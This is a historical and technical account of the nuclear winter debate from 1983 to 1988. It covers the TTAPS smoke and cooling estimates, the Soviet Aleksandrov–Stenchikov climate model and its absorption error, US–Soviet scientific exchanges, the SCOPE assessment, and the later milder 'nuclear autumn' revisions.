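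Scientists had poor data for every row of the table. They estimated the fuel in cities from a few surveys of American buildings, and the smoke per ton of fuel from laboratory fires and deliberate forest burns. They then multiplied the four quantities together, so if each value were 80% too high, the result would be about ten times too high.

The area of burned city was at the upper limit of what Levi and Rothman thought possible. To burn that much, the two sides would have to spread 1,000 megatons evenly over almost every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Real war plans would probably aim many warheads at the same places, perhaps 60 at Moscow alone, leaving little for the later ones to burn. But Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, did their own analysis of the fuels and concluded that the fires could produce more than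 100 million tons of black smoke.

### How high the smoke goes and how long it stays

Smoke does the most harm if it rises above the weather. In the lower part of the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, rain normally clears small soot particles in a few days to a week. Particles in the upper troposphere may last one or two weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 kilometers over the middle latitudes, they can stay up for more than a year, as the fallout from large tests did.

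Levi and Rothman expected smoke from forest fires to reach altitudes of 1 to 5 kilometers, and smoke from most city fires to reach 1 to 7 kilometers. Only a firestorm was likely to push smoke into the stratosphere. The plume over Hamburg in 1943 may have reached 13 kilometers, but only about 5% of Second World War fire raids caused firestorms.

Dust behaves differently from smoke because the fireball itself carries much of the dust into the stratosphere. In the TTAPS results, smoke therefore caused the severe cold and dust prolonged it. Temperatures fell much further with smoke alone than with dust alone, but recovered sooner. Dust alone lowered them by at most 7 °C, but they were still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

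These lifetimes are based on the normal atmosphere, but smoke would change it. Sagan pointed out that warm, smoky air above cold ground would suppress the rising currents that make rain, so the smoke might last longer than TTAPS had assumed.

### Why smoke cools the ground

Smoke absorbs sunlight strongly but lets most infrared radiation through, so the ground loses sunlight while still radiating heat away. Greenhouse gases let most sunlight through and absorb infrared strongly, which is why people sometimes call the effect of smoke an inverse greenhouse effect.

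The models produced cooling even though dark smoke makes the Earth as a whole absorb more sunlight. Cess explains why in *Nuclear War*, a 1985 paper on smoke and solar radiation. Normally the sun heats the ground and rising air carries the heat upward, so the ground and the lower atmosphere warm and cool together. Thick smoke heats the air above the ground instead. Warm air doesn't mix with colder air below it, so the ground and the smoky air no longer warm and cool together. The smoke layer sends part of its energy down as infrared radiation and the rest out to space, and the part sent down does not make up for the lost sunlight. Thinner smoke might not stop the mixing, and then it could warm the ground slightly.

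Levi and Rothman use a deliberately crude model to show how much the smoke's height matters. In it, smoke absorbs all sunlight and no infrared, greenhouse gases absorb all infrared and no sunlight, and air never rises or sinks. Without smoke, the ground temperature is 30 °C. If the smoke lies below the greenhouse gases, it is 9 °C, because the gases still trap heat. If the smoke lies above them, it is −39 °C, because the smoke radiates half of the energy back to space and the gases no longer add warmth. Height also mattered in more realistic calculations, but less. In one, the ground cooled by 32 °C when the smoke was evenly distributed up to 10 kilometers, and by 22 °C when most of it was near the ground.

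### What a tenth of the smoke would do

How much light smoke blocks depends on its optical depth, *t*, which is the mass of smoke above each square meter multiplied by the area each gram can shade. A fraction exp(−*t*) of a vertical beam passes straight through.

Suppose that fires put 150 million tons of soot into the air and that it spreads evenly over the northern hemisphere, which has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square meters. That is 0.59 grams above each square meter. If each gram absorbs as much light as a black screen of 5 square meters, then

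*t* = 0.59 × 5 ≈ 2.9, and exp(−2.9) ≈ 0.05

About 5% of the beam gets through, and the sky is darker than a heavy overcast. With a tenth of the soot, *t* is 0.29, about 75% gets through, and the sky is hazy.

Five square meters per gram is the top of the range Levi and Rothman give, which starts at 2. At 2, the value TTAPS used, about 31% of the light from an overhead sun passes through the larger amount of soot and 89% through the smaller. But the sun is rarely overhead, and when it is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke. At 5 square meters per gram, only 0.3% of that light gets through the larger amount and 56% through the smaller.

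An equally large error in the other direction would matter much less. Ten times as much soot would block nearly all the remaining light, but so little was left that the ground would hardly get colder at first, although the darkness would last longer. The National Academies' *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, part of an American review published in 1985, calls this saturation. Its base case had 180 million tons of smoke over the middle latitudes. By its estimate, that could fall to 40 or 50 million tons before the loss of light and the cooling began to shrink rapidly.

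Scientists could not say which side of that boundary a war would fall on. The same American review estimated that a war could produce 20 to 650 million tons of smoke, and Levi and Rothman estimated 4 to 318 million. In a computer simulation at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, about 150 million tons of smoke in July cooled the areas beneath it by as much as 30 to 35 °C. With a tenth as much smoke, only a few places cooled, and only by a few degrees.

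### The TTAPS results

The TTAPS paper estimated that in many wars of several thousand megatons, average light could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In the base case, the land cooled by about 30 °C within 20 days. It stayed below freezing for about three months and was still colder than normal after a year.

These figures are for the middle of a continent on a planet without oceans. Water holds so much heat that the sea would cool by only a few degrees, and winds would carry some of its warmth inland. The group estimated that this would reduce the cooling by about 30% in continental interiors and 70% on the coasts. A drop of 30 °C would then be about 21 °C inland and 9 °C by the sea.

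In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan mentioned a correction of about 30% for the movement of air but left it out of the discussion that followed, to keep "a small margin of safety". He also left out the possibility that the smoke would last longer than expected, which would have made the effects worse. With or without these adjustments, harvests would suffer long before temperatures reached −15 °C. Sagan wrote that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn, and that a drop of only 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada.

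In the most quoted TTAPS scenario, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each, or 100 megatons in total, explode over the centers of 100 cities in the two alliances. This attack had 2% of the base case's yield but produced about 60% as much smoke and an equally sharp, though shorter, cooling. According to NASA's abstract of the TTAPS paper, 100 megatons would be enough to bring months of subfreezing temperatures to a northern summer.

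Levi and Rothman objected that the TTAPS group's 100-megaton case used different assumptions from its base case. The group had doubled the amount of fuel in city centers, doubled the share of each city that counted as its center, and more than doubled the share of the fuel that became lasting smoke. Together these changes produced almost ten times as much smoke as the base-case values would have. Levi and Rothman also calculated that the burned area equaled a tenth of the built-up area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. A 100-megaton war could perhaps cause a nuclear winter, but only if it were a deliberate attempt to burn city centers.

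### The Soviet model

The TTAPS model simulated a single column of air. It could follow particles of different sizes as they clumped together and fell, and it ran fast enough to test many scenarios. But a single column has no winds, so the group had to assume that the smoke covered the northern hemisphere evenly from the start. Real smoke would begin as separate plumes, and sunlight through the gaps between them would warm the ground.

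A general circulation model calculates winds, temperature and rain over the whole globe in three dimensions. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Computing Center of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, were the first to use one for nuclear winter. They submitted *On a Computational Experiment Modeling the Climatic Consequences of Nuclear War* (1984) to a Soviet journal in September 1983, three months before the TTAPS paper came out. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) compares the designs of the two studies.

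| | TTAPS | Aleksandrov and Stenchikov |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal detail | None | Cells of 12° latitude by 15° longitude |
| Vertical levels | 60, up to 38 km | 2, up to the top of the troposphere |
| Ocean | None in the main runs | A well-mixed upper layer |
| Seasons | None | None |
| Length of run | 300 days | 400 days |
| Number of runs | Many | One |
| Smoke | About 225 million tons in the base case | About 150 million tons |

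The Soviet model was coarse even for its time. It divided the world into 360 cells, each roughly 1,300 by 1,200 kilometers at the latitude of southern France. But it included winds and an ocean, and the lack of these was the main reason to doubt the TTAPS temperatures. Like TTAPS, it produced severe cold. Sagan, who had seen an early version, reported that 40 days after the simulated war, temperatures had dropped by 15 to more than 40 °C over much of the globe. The worst cooling was in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia, far from most of the targets. The simulated winds also shifted into a pattern that carried smoke around the world.

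With only two levels, the model could show little about how high the smoke would rise, and it stopped where the stratosphere begins. It used sunlight averaged over the year, so it could not distinguish a war in July from one in January, although a summer war would damage crops much more. Neither model included the smoke's effect on the rainfall that would wash it out. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov also started from a given amount of smoke, so their work tested the American argument's steps from smoke to cold, but not the earlier ones from warheads to smoke.

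The models also produced cooling in somewhat different ways. Cess found that Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had put a layer of purely absorbing dust above their model's two atmospheric levels. For the first 30 days, this layer stopped most of the sunlight before it reached the air below, so the smoke underneath made little difference. They assumed that half of the energy the dust absorbed came down again as infrared radiation, so the model's atmosphere in effect still received half its usual energy. In the TTAPS model, smoke caused most of the cooling. Cess thought that comparing the early models' results would not mean much, because they treated smoke and dust so differently. Their agreement is some evidence that blocking enough sunlight would chill the continents even with an ocean nearby, but weak evidence for any particular temperature. How independent the Soviet work was of the American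 is a separate question.

### Sagan's threshold

Sagan used the TTAPS results to argue that nuclear winter had a rough threshold. Below it, each additional explosion would make little difference to the climate, and above it the effects would quickly become severe. He put the threshold at about 100 million tons of smoke released almost at once, or a few hundred explosions over cities. For attacks on missile silos, which mainly raise dust, he estimated 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level. In discussing policy, he combined these into a single range of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads.

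A first strike, an attack meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before it can use them, would cross the threshold. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each also had several dozen bomber bases and other military targets. An attacker would need two or three warheads for each target, or between 2,200 and 4,500 in all. The smoke and dust would reach the attacker's own country within about ten days, so a first strike would be national suicide even if the victim never fired back. Sagan concluded that the two countries should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, so that no war could cross the threshold.

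The argument depends on what leaders know. Sagan compared nuclear winter to a doomsday machine, a device that destroys everyone if war breaks out, and remarked that such a machine is useless if the enemy doesn't know about it. He thought that having prominent scientists involved on both sides would ensure that both governments heard about nuclear winter. A government that believed in it would have a new reason not to strike first, but could relax only if it thought its rival shared that belief.

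The main weakness of the threshold is that cooling depends on smoke rather than on the number of warheads. In one of Sagan's own scenarios, 2,250 large warheads hit military targets, raising dust but starting no fires, and the land cools by about 10 °C. In the 100-megaton attack, fewer than half as many warheads, all much smaller, cause far sharper cooling because they burn cities. Sagan acknowledged that his range applied only to arsenals like those of 1983.

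The argument is also weakest for a first strike, which aims at silos, since many American silos stood among farmland and brush. In the TTAPS base case, the 4,000 megatons that both sides together used against military targets produced only 80 million tons of smoke, less than Sagan's threshold, and nearly all of that figure rested on a guess about how much forest would burn. One country's first strike would presumably produce less. Dust would add to the cooling, and Sagan could fairly reply that many bases and command centers, especially in Europe and Asia, were close to forests or towns. He also argued that the victim would probably retaliate, and that 500 surviving warheads used against cities would be enough to cause a climatic catastrophe. But fear of retaliation was already the main deterrent to a first strike. Whether a first strike would be suicidal without retaliation depended on fires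 around military targets, one of the least certain parts of the calculation.

A threshold could also tempt a country to fight just below it. Sagan considered an attacker who destroys a limited number of targets and hopes the victim won't retaliate for fear of causing a nuclear winter. He thought this would be too risky to appeal to an attacker, because too many of the victim's weapons would survive and nobody could predict how the victim would react. He was more worried about the burrowing warheads that Romero also expected planners to want. He thought they would be ideal for a first strike, because even several thousand of them might not cause a nuclear winter.

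A treaty limit on warheads, though, had one great advantage over a limit on smoke, which was that it would be easier to verify. An American strategist had proposed that the two countries promise not to target cities, the largest source of smoke. Sagan saw some symbolic value in this but pointed out that nobody could verify it, because a country could change a missile's target coordinates back an hour after inspectors had checked them.

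## Soviet and American scientists working on nuclear winter, 1983–1985

Sagan counted on scientists in both countries to bring nuclear winter to their governments' attention. They could start quickly in 1983 because American and Soviet climate researchers had been working together for about ten years. The two governments had signed agreements on scientific cooperation in 1972, and the one on environmental protection had eleven working groups on subjects from climate to earthquake prediction.

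*A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021) credits the success of these projects mostly to mid-level scientists, who learned each other's languages and exchanged Christmas cards. The work was harder for the Soviet participants. They needed official permission for joint work, had to be careful around the KGB (the Soviet security service), and often struggled with English. When Amramina looked for people to interview decades later, 23 Americans readily agreed but only 11 Russians did.

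### Aleksandrov's visits to Colorado

Vladimir Aleksandrov, who later ran the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter, came to climate research through computing. According to the CIA, his superiors moved him from the physics of gases and plasmas to climatology in 1976. Two years later they sent him to the United States to study general circulation models and write a version that slow Soviet computers could run. He returned in 1980 and 1982. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado let him use its Cray-1 supercomputer, and he went home with two versions of an American climate model, something the Soviet weather service had been unable to get.

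*An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure 1986) traces the Soviet nuclear winter model to a two-level American design. The design was not secret, since RAND had documented it in a 1971 report and a Leningrad publisher had issued a Russian translation in 1978. The Computing Center in Moscow combined it with a simple model of the upper ocean and used the combined model to study problems such as greenhouse warming. Simulating one year took 40 hours on the center's BESM-6 computer and would have taken about eight minutes on a Cray-1.

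Aleksandrov also made friends. The Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War* (2016) recounts how he stayed with Michael MacCracken, a climate scientist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and talked to students at MacCracken's son's school. When MacCracken gave a brunch for him, the local newspaper reported a "secret talk" between Soviet scientists and the clergy. Three months later, in Moscow, Aleksandrov introduced MacCracken to an "Uncle Yuri", presumably a KGB officer, who wanted to hear about the brunch. American intelligence officials were also suspicious, worrying that visitors might use American supercomputers to break codes or design weapons. In 1986 the Reagan administration sought to restrict Soviet access.

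### From Massachusetts to the Senate

Georgy Golitsyn, of the Institute of Atmospheric Physics in Moscow, attended the April 1983 review of the TTAPS results in Massachusetts, and Aleksandrov had obtained the study by then. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took charge of the Soviet effort. By August, Aleksandrov and his colleague Georgiy Stenchikov had a report printed in English for the International Seminar on Nuclear War at Erice in Sicily. The CIA found this speed highly unusual, since such work would normally have taken years in a country short of fast computers and even computer paper.

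At Erice, Velikhov and Edward Teller signed an agreement to share their countries' assessments of nuclear winter and to collaborate on simulations. But Teller soon became a prominent skeptic, and in July 1984 two Soviet scientists wrote in the newspaper *Izvestiya* that American weapons designers were casting doubt on the findings to please "aggressive politicians".

Aleksandrov presented his results again in Helsinki that September. In *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, his colleague Tarko recalls an elderly Finnish philosopher saying that he had gone through the whole war and never been so scared. Tarko remembers the Helsinki talk as Aleksandrov's first on the subject, although the Erice seminar had taken place a month earlier.

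The large public conference in Washington followed on October 31 and November 1, with a satellite link that let scientists in Moscow take part. Sagan used the occasion to ask the Soviet scientists for three things that Americans could not easily get for themselves:

- the sizes of the dust particles from Soviet atmospheric tests before 1963
- measurements of smoke from large fires in the Soviet Union
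- Soviet views on what kind of nuclear war was most likely

They provided none of these. The following September, Turco complained that in eight months the Soviet side had produced no substantial data and shown little sign of objective analysis.

On December 8, 1983, Velikhov and Aleksandrov spoke at a forum that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield had organized in Washington. Velikhov said that both countries' scientists had found that 100 megatons could cause a nuclear winter. His colleagues had taken up this scenario only after hearing about it at the earlier Washington conference, and they used TTAPS's smoke figures to simulate it. According to Tarko, Kennedy stressed that American and Soviet scientists had made their calculations independently, which increased confidence in the results.

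### The Moscow meeting of August 1984

The Erice agreement led to a five-day meeting in Moscow in August 1984, attended by 27 Soviet scientists and five Americans. According to Goure, the Soviet scientists disagreed among themselves. Nikita Moiseyev, the deputy director of the Computing Center, argued that they had adequately resolved the question of nuclear winter and should move on to other problems. Mikhail Budyko, a leading Soviet climatologist, wanted more research first. He pointed out that small differences in how models represent the atmosphere can produce very different results, and he complained of too much duplication. He suggested testing the theory against other evidence, such as differences between the seasons, the climate record of the past century and prehistoric mass extinctions.

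Stenchikov presented the main technical advance, a simulation in which the model's winds carried the smoke. In the original Soviet run, the smoke stayed where the modelers had put it. He submitted a paper on this, *Numerical modeling of the nuclear winter taking into account of aerosol spreading* (Stenchikov 1986), to a Soviet journal that September. Goure, who rarely praises Soviet work, acknowledges that it was ahead of similar American simulations.

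The meeting added nothing on how much smoke a war would produce, the most uncertain part of the calculation. The program listed two Soviet papers on large fires, but the organizers canceled both. Moiseyev said the Computing Center had put off further research on fires because they were too hard to model. In October he told a meeting in Paris that the work was under way after all but would take several years. He also said field experiments would probably have to be limited to forest plots about 100 meters square.

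### The SCOPE assessment

Preparation for a larger international study began before the TTAPS group published its results. According to the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), its parent body, the International Council of Scientific Unions, called in September 1982 for a report on the effects of nuclear war that would be "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable". SCOPE took on the work and called the project ENUWAR. In the interview *Gilbert F. White*, the American geographer and former SCOPE president recalls that organizing the project took a year because the committee refused to start without both American and Soviet participants.

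The scientists met in cities including Stockholm, Leningrad, Paris and Toronto. *Executive Summary of Volume I*, by Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, describes how the first volume moves from the weapons and the possible course of a war to fires, smoke, atmospheric changes and long-term radiation. A second volume covers ecology and farming. According to SCOPE, the scientists looked for a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case estimates at each step.

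Soviet scientists often preferred the worst case. The CIA reports that they urged Western colleagues to consider wars of around 20,000 megatons, four times the TTAPS base case. In 1985 a group under Yuri Svirezhev at the Computing Center offered SCOPE a study of the ecological effects. One of its scenarios assumed fires across four million square kilometers outside the cities, eight times the area in TTAPS, and it used the original Soviet temperatures, which were much too low. Western scientists criticized the study so heavily that SCOPE, despite having Soviet members, gave it only minor consideration. The Computing Center published it unchanged, and Svirezhev handed out copies when SCOPE presented its own report in Washington in September 1985.

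Turco summarizes the report in *The Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. The report concluded that a nuclear winter was a clear possibility, given some 24,000 warheads and the large amounts of fuel in cities, but that significant uncertainties remained. It also warned of possible mass starvation throughout the northern hemisphere and in central Africa, partly because of the climate and partly because a war would destroy much of what farming and food transport depend on. That destruction would threaten food supplies even if the cooling were mild, so the warning about starvation was better supported than any particular temperature estimate.

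SCOPE came close to producing a joint assessment, but the Soviet role was limited. The first volume (1986), by Pittock, Ackerman, Crutzen, MacCracken, Shapiro and Turco, lists Aleksandrov and Golitsyn among its seven collaborators. None of the six main authors was Soviet. Three of them, Crutzen, Ackerman and Turco, had also written the papers that started the subject, so the report's agreement with those papers was not independent confirmation. Governments did not negotiate the text, although they had partly negotiated UNSCEAR's 1958 report.

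Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid on March 31, 1985, before the assessment was finished. He had spoken at a disarmament meeting in Córdoba. Nobody has established what happened to him. He left a wife and daughter. *The Night After*, a Soviet book on nuclear winter published later that year, described his simulation without naming him.

### How independent the Soviet results were

Soviet spokesmen said the two countries' scientists had reached the same conclusions independently, and many people in the West repeated the claim. Tarko still maintains this. But he also writes that in early 1983 a group of climate scientists, including Aleksandrov, agreed on a joint scenario that specified how much material the fires would put into the atmosphere, how high it would go and how large the particles would be. Giving two models the same inputs is a good way to compare the models, but it can't show whether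 the inputs are right.

Goure lists where Aleksandrov and Stenchikov got what they needed.

| Part of the calculation | Source |
|---|---|
| Size of the war | An early TTAPS draft, with 10,000 megatons |
| Area of forest burned | Crutzen and Birks, with a million square kilometers |
| Properties of smoke and dust | TTAPS, misinterpreted |
| Winds and air temperature | The two-level American model |
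| Ocean temperature | A simple ocean model that the Computing Center had added |

The CIA reached a similar conclusion in December 1984. It found that Soviet research came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models" and was closer to replication than to verification. The Soviet scientists had not tested how their results changed with different assumptions or published enough detail for others to see exactly what they had done. They had also shown little enthusiasm for proposals to run Soviet and American models on the same inputs.

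Both of these critics had their own interests. The CIA was looking for Soviet propaganda, and the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for Goure's study. The CIA assessment also contains at least one gross error. It puts the smoke from the 100-megaton attack at 130 trillion tons, a million times too much, probably because someone confused tons with grams. But Goure had help from MacCracken and other scientists who knew the Soviet modelers well, and Tarko's account of the joint scenario supports the main point.

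The misinterpretation in the table shows how little the agreement between the two countries' results proved. Particles in the air weaken a beam of sunlight by absorbing some of it and scattering the rest, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. In the TTAPS study, smoke absorbed about half of the light it intercepted and dust about 1%. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov took the figure for absorption and scattering combined and treated all of it as absorption. Their smoke and dust therefore had an absorption optical depth of 7, when it should have been about a third of that. Stenchikov later used 2.2. The fraction of a vertical beam that escapes absorption is

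exp(−7) ≈ 0.001 in the original run, and exp(−2.2) ≈ 0.11 with the later value

MacCracken calculated that the mistake had the same effect as putting about a billion tons of smoke into the air, more than four times as much as in the TTAPS base case. Soviet scientists could still say that their results closely matched the American ones, especially for the first 20 days, because the effect of smoke saturates and the excess barely changed the early temperatures. The Soviet model gave the same average cooling over northern land, 15 °C, for the 10,000-megaton war and for the 100-megaton one, where the optical depth was 3. The main difference was that temperatures took about a year to recover after the larger war and about three months after the smaller. The agreement with TTAPS on early temperatures was therefore very weak evidence that either team had the amount of smoke right.

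### What the Soviet scientists added

Severe cooling still appeared in the Soviet model, which included winds and an ocean, although the exaggerated absorption made the result less convincing. The CIA conceded in a footnote to its assessment that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original and independent. Turco and Starley Thompson, a modeler at NCAR, at first dismissed the Soviet model as weak and primitive, but later withdrew the criticism and praised Aleksandrov as a pioneer.

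*Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war* (1984), an American study by Covey, Schneider and Thompson, soon provided a better check. It used a three-dimensional model with smoke of absorption optical depth 3. In the simulation, the interiors of continents could drop well below freezing within days in any season. This supported the Soviet finding without repeating the Soviet mistake, but the study also began with an assumed amount of smoke. The two groups then worked together. Ginzburg's *The “nuclear winter” theory development in the works of G.S. Golitsyn* lists a joint 1984 paper by Thompson, Aleksandrov, Stenchikov and others on their three-dimensional model calculations.

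Golitsyn's group had a better claim to independence. Golitsyn and his colleague Alexander Ginzburg had both published papers on Martian dust storms in 1973. They had studied how a dusty atmosphere heats up while the ground below it cools, and in 1983 they applied this to smoke on Earth. They predicted that the heated air would become very stable and that droughts might follow on the continents. They reasoned about the physics separately from the American group, although the Americans had also started by studying Mars. But Golitsyn and Ginzburg relied on Western figures for the fires and smoke, mainly those of Crutzen and Birks.

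Original Soviet data eventually appeared. In 1986 Golitsyn and Ginzburg reexamined the great Siberian forest fires of 1915 and concluded that the fires had burned only a tenth of the area given in earlier reports. In 1988, more than four years after Sagan had asked for measurements of smoke, a Soviet journal published a group of papers on how smoke from various burning materials absorbs and scatters light.

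### Private doubts and public certainty

The CIA also found that Soviet scientists admitted privately that large uncertainties remained and that errors in their own work had made the results too severe. They still said publicly that the effects were certain and catastrophic, which amazed Western colleagues who heard both versions.

Some public statements went far beyond what the models could support. In August 1984 Moiseyev wrote that the effects of even a 100-megaton war would last long enough to end life on Earth. Aleksandrov told readers of *Moscow News* that the glaciers of Tibet would melt and flood the frozen continents. The predicted flood resulted from the model's crude design, in which the hot, smoky upper layer reached down to the high mountains.

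Stenchikov and P. Carl of the East German Academy of Sciences corrected the absorption error in 1985. They also put less soot in the upper air and let rain remove some of it. The average cooling over northern land fell to between 8 and 10 °C, and temperatures recovered in 50 to 70 days. Some regions, including central North America and Siberia, still cooled by 20 to 40 °C. Stenchikov described the new results in *The Night After*, but Velikhov, who edited the book, gave only the older, more extreme figures in his introduction. In January 1986 Velikhov still predicted that the northern hemisphere would cool by 30 to 50 °C.

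The contrast was only partial. Golitsyn called for more research in a Soviet book of 1984, and Aleksandrov ended his paper at Erice that year by saying that scientists needed to study fires, soot and how the air cleans itself. Some scientists also had a respectable reason for emphasizing the worst case, since it is often sensible to plan for the worst when a mistake could be catastrophic. The physicist Sergei Kapitza argued openly for this emphasis in an American magazine in 1985. The CIA remarked that Soviet scientists were not the only ones who exaggerated.

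Still, the exaggeration made Soviet support less valuable as evidence. If Velikhov would have announced a catastrophe whatever the models showed, an American official could learn little from his announcement. The private conversations were more informative, and they happened only because the scientists met so often. These meetings let Soviet scientists speak as partners of the Americans, but they also showed the Americans how weak some of the Soviet work was.

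### The claim that the KGB invented nuclear winter

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, said the KGB had created the "myth" of nuclear winter. The British columnist Ridley repeats his story from a book by Rupert Darwall. In this version, KGB head Yuri Andropov ordered the Academy of Sciences to write a frightening report that would encourage protests against American missiles in West Germany. Soviet scientists adapted research by Kirill Kondratyev on how desert dust storms cool the ground, and the KGB passed the idea to Western peace activists. Tretyakov had no part in this himself but had heard about it from colleagues and read about it at the KGB's training institute. Ridley concedes that the colleagues may have been exaggerating.

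The idea of nuclear winter has a well-documented American and Western European history. RAND published a study of nuclear war's effects on weather and climate in 1966. The TTAPS group took up the subject in 1981, and in 1982 Crutzen, a Dutchman working in West Germany, and Birks, an American, introduced the role of smoke. The CIA, which had strong reason to expose a Soviet hoax, dated the start of Soviet research to 1983 and complained that it copied American work. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that the KGB had planted the idea on the Americans.

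Kondratyev is also an unlikely source of the hoax. His paper on nuclear war and climate (Kondrat'ev, Moskalenko and Gusev 1985) reached its journal in February 1984, two months after *Science* published the TTAPS study. The CIA reports that he thought Aleksandrov's conclusions went far beyond what his limited work justified. In 1986 he suggested that the regions under attack might have a "nuclear summer", because soot would strengthen the greenhouse effect there.

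The KGB may well have helped to spread the idea of nuclear winter once it existed, and Tretyakov's colleagues may have boasted as if they had invented it. Soviet officials certainly promoted the theory abroad. From August to October 1984, Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners mentioned it about once a week. It got much less attention at home. Tarko complains that Soviet newspapers printed only brief notes, mostly drawn from Western sources, and that the Soviet public never really learned about a danger its own scientists were describing to the Pope and the US Senate.

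## How the estimates were revised and how both governments responded, 1984–1988

American nuclear weapons scientists had calculated severe cooling before the public heard of nuclear winter. In August 1983, a team at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads and 5,300 megatons. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), the team estimated that smoke could block at least 90% of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. Average land temperatures might fall by 5 to 10 °C, and those in the middle of continents by as much as 30 °C. Crutzen and Birks's paper had prompted the study, and the team already knew of the TTAPS work, so its results were only partly independent confirmation of theirs.

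The TTAPS findings surprised Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, and he looked for ways to refute them. With help from the laboratory's staff, he published a critique in *Nature*, but he admitted there that nuclear winter "has not been excluded". From then on, most of the scientific argument was about how much smoke a war would produce, how severe the cooling would be and how long it would last.

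### What the better models changed

On December 11, 1984, the National Academy of Sciences released a review funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for research on the effects of nuclear weapons. The committee started from the TTAPS calculation and found a "clear possibility" that a major war would severely affect much of the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the effects fell near the mild end of its range or scientists had overlooked something that would reduce them. It would not endorse any particular temperature estimate.

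*Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, gives the cooling in the Academy's base case as 50 to 77 °F for several weeks in summer. Temperatures of 10 and 25 °C equal 50 and 77 °F, so the auditors almost certainly converted a drop of 10 to 25 °C as if it were a temperature reading. The correct drop is 18 to 45 °F.

By early 1985, American three-dimensional models could calculate how simulated winds moved the smoke and simulated rain washed it out, which the TTAPS model could not do. The first results appear in the Department of Defense's *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985), a report that Congress had ordered. In the models, rain removed much of the low-lying smoke while winds were still spreading it, so less remained to block the sun. But sunlight heated the remaining smoke and made it rise, which could keep it in the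 air longer, so the height at which the smoke started might matter less than scientists had thought.

The season mattered more. In summer, sunlight largely determines how warm the continents are, so smoke cools them sharply. In winter, sunlight is weak and the continents already depend on heat that the air carries in from the oceans, so smoke makes less difference.

Heat stored in the oceans was the other main reason for milder estimates. MacCracken (1988), in *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, uses volcanoes to show its effect. A simple formula that ignores this heat predicts that the haze from a big eruption would cool the world by about 2.4 °C, but past eruptions with that much haze seem to have cooled it by only about a third of that.

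Estimates of the quantity of smoke also fell, but this changed the cooling less than one might expect. MacCracken's illustration starts with 2,000 explosions of 500 kilotons over cities and suburbs, which burn 100,000 square kilometers. With 30 kilograms of fuel burned per square meter, 2% of it turning into soot, and rain removing half of the soot at once,

soot left = 100,000 km² × 30 kg/m² × 0.02 × 0.5 = 30 million tons

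This is less than a seventh of the 225 million tons of smoke in the TTAPS base case. But MacCracken counted only the black soot, and he assumed each gram absorbs as much light as a black screen of 10 square meters, five times the TTAPS value for smoke. Spread evenly over the northern hemisphere, his soot has an absorption optical depth of about 1.2, and the TTAPS smoke about 1.8. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, 9% of the light gets through MacCracken's soot.

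Joyce Penner, another Livermore scientist, wrote in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) that published values still allowed anything from fairly minor to massive effects on the climate. MacCracken gives Penner's range for the optical depth as about 0.1 to 5. At the same sun angle, 82% of the light gets through at the lower value and almost none at the higher.

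| Estimate | Cooling over land | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS base case, 1983 | About 30 °C, before allowing for oceans | Below freezing for three months, colder than normal for over a year |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 10 to 25 °C in summer | Several weeks, then below normal for months |
| Two- and three-dimensional American models, as the CIA summed them up in 1984 | About 10 °C | Not given |
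| Later models, as MacCracken summed them up in 1988 | 10 to 20 °C in summer, with dips to near or below freezing | Weeks, then perhaps several degrees for a year or more |

The estimates in the table are for different wars and places, so they are only roughly comparable. Estimates of peak cooling clearly fell, and months of unbroken frost in summer no longer looked likely. The long, mild phase was a newer concern, because smoke that rose into the stratosphere could spread around the world and make farming harder while survivors were trying to recover.

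One effect, ozone loss, began to look worse. Scientists had estimated that the fireballs of a nuclear war in the mid-1980s would destroy 15 to 20% of the ozone that shields the northern hemisphere from ultraviolet light. According to MacCracken, hot smoke might raise that to 50% or more by heating the stratosphere and pushing ozone up to heights where sunlight destroys it, though these calculations had only just begun.

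### Why people took "nuclear autumn" for a refutation

Thompson and Schneider (1986) took the milder estimates they had helped produce to a wider public in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. It appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had argued for a threshold. They had worked on one of the first American three-dimensional studies, so the revision came from within the field. They now thought the most apocalyptic outcomes extremely unlikely, but not that the climatic effects would be negligible. People began to call the milder picture "nuclear autumn".

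Five months later, Seitz (1986) wrote in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*, that the theory had been "laid to rest" alongside the energy crisis and the population bomb. *Nature* published Penner's article on the huge range of possible effects the same month.

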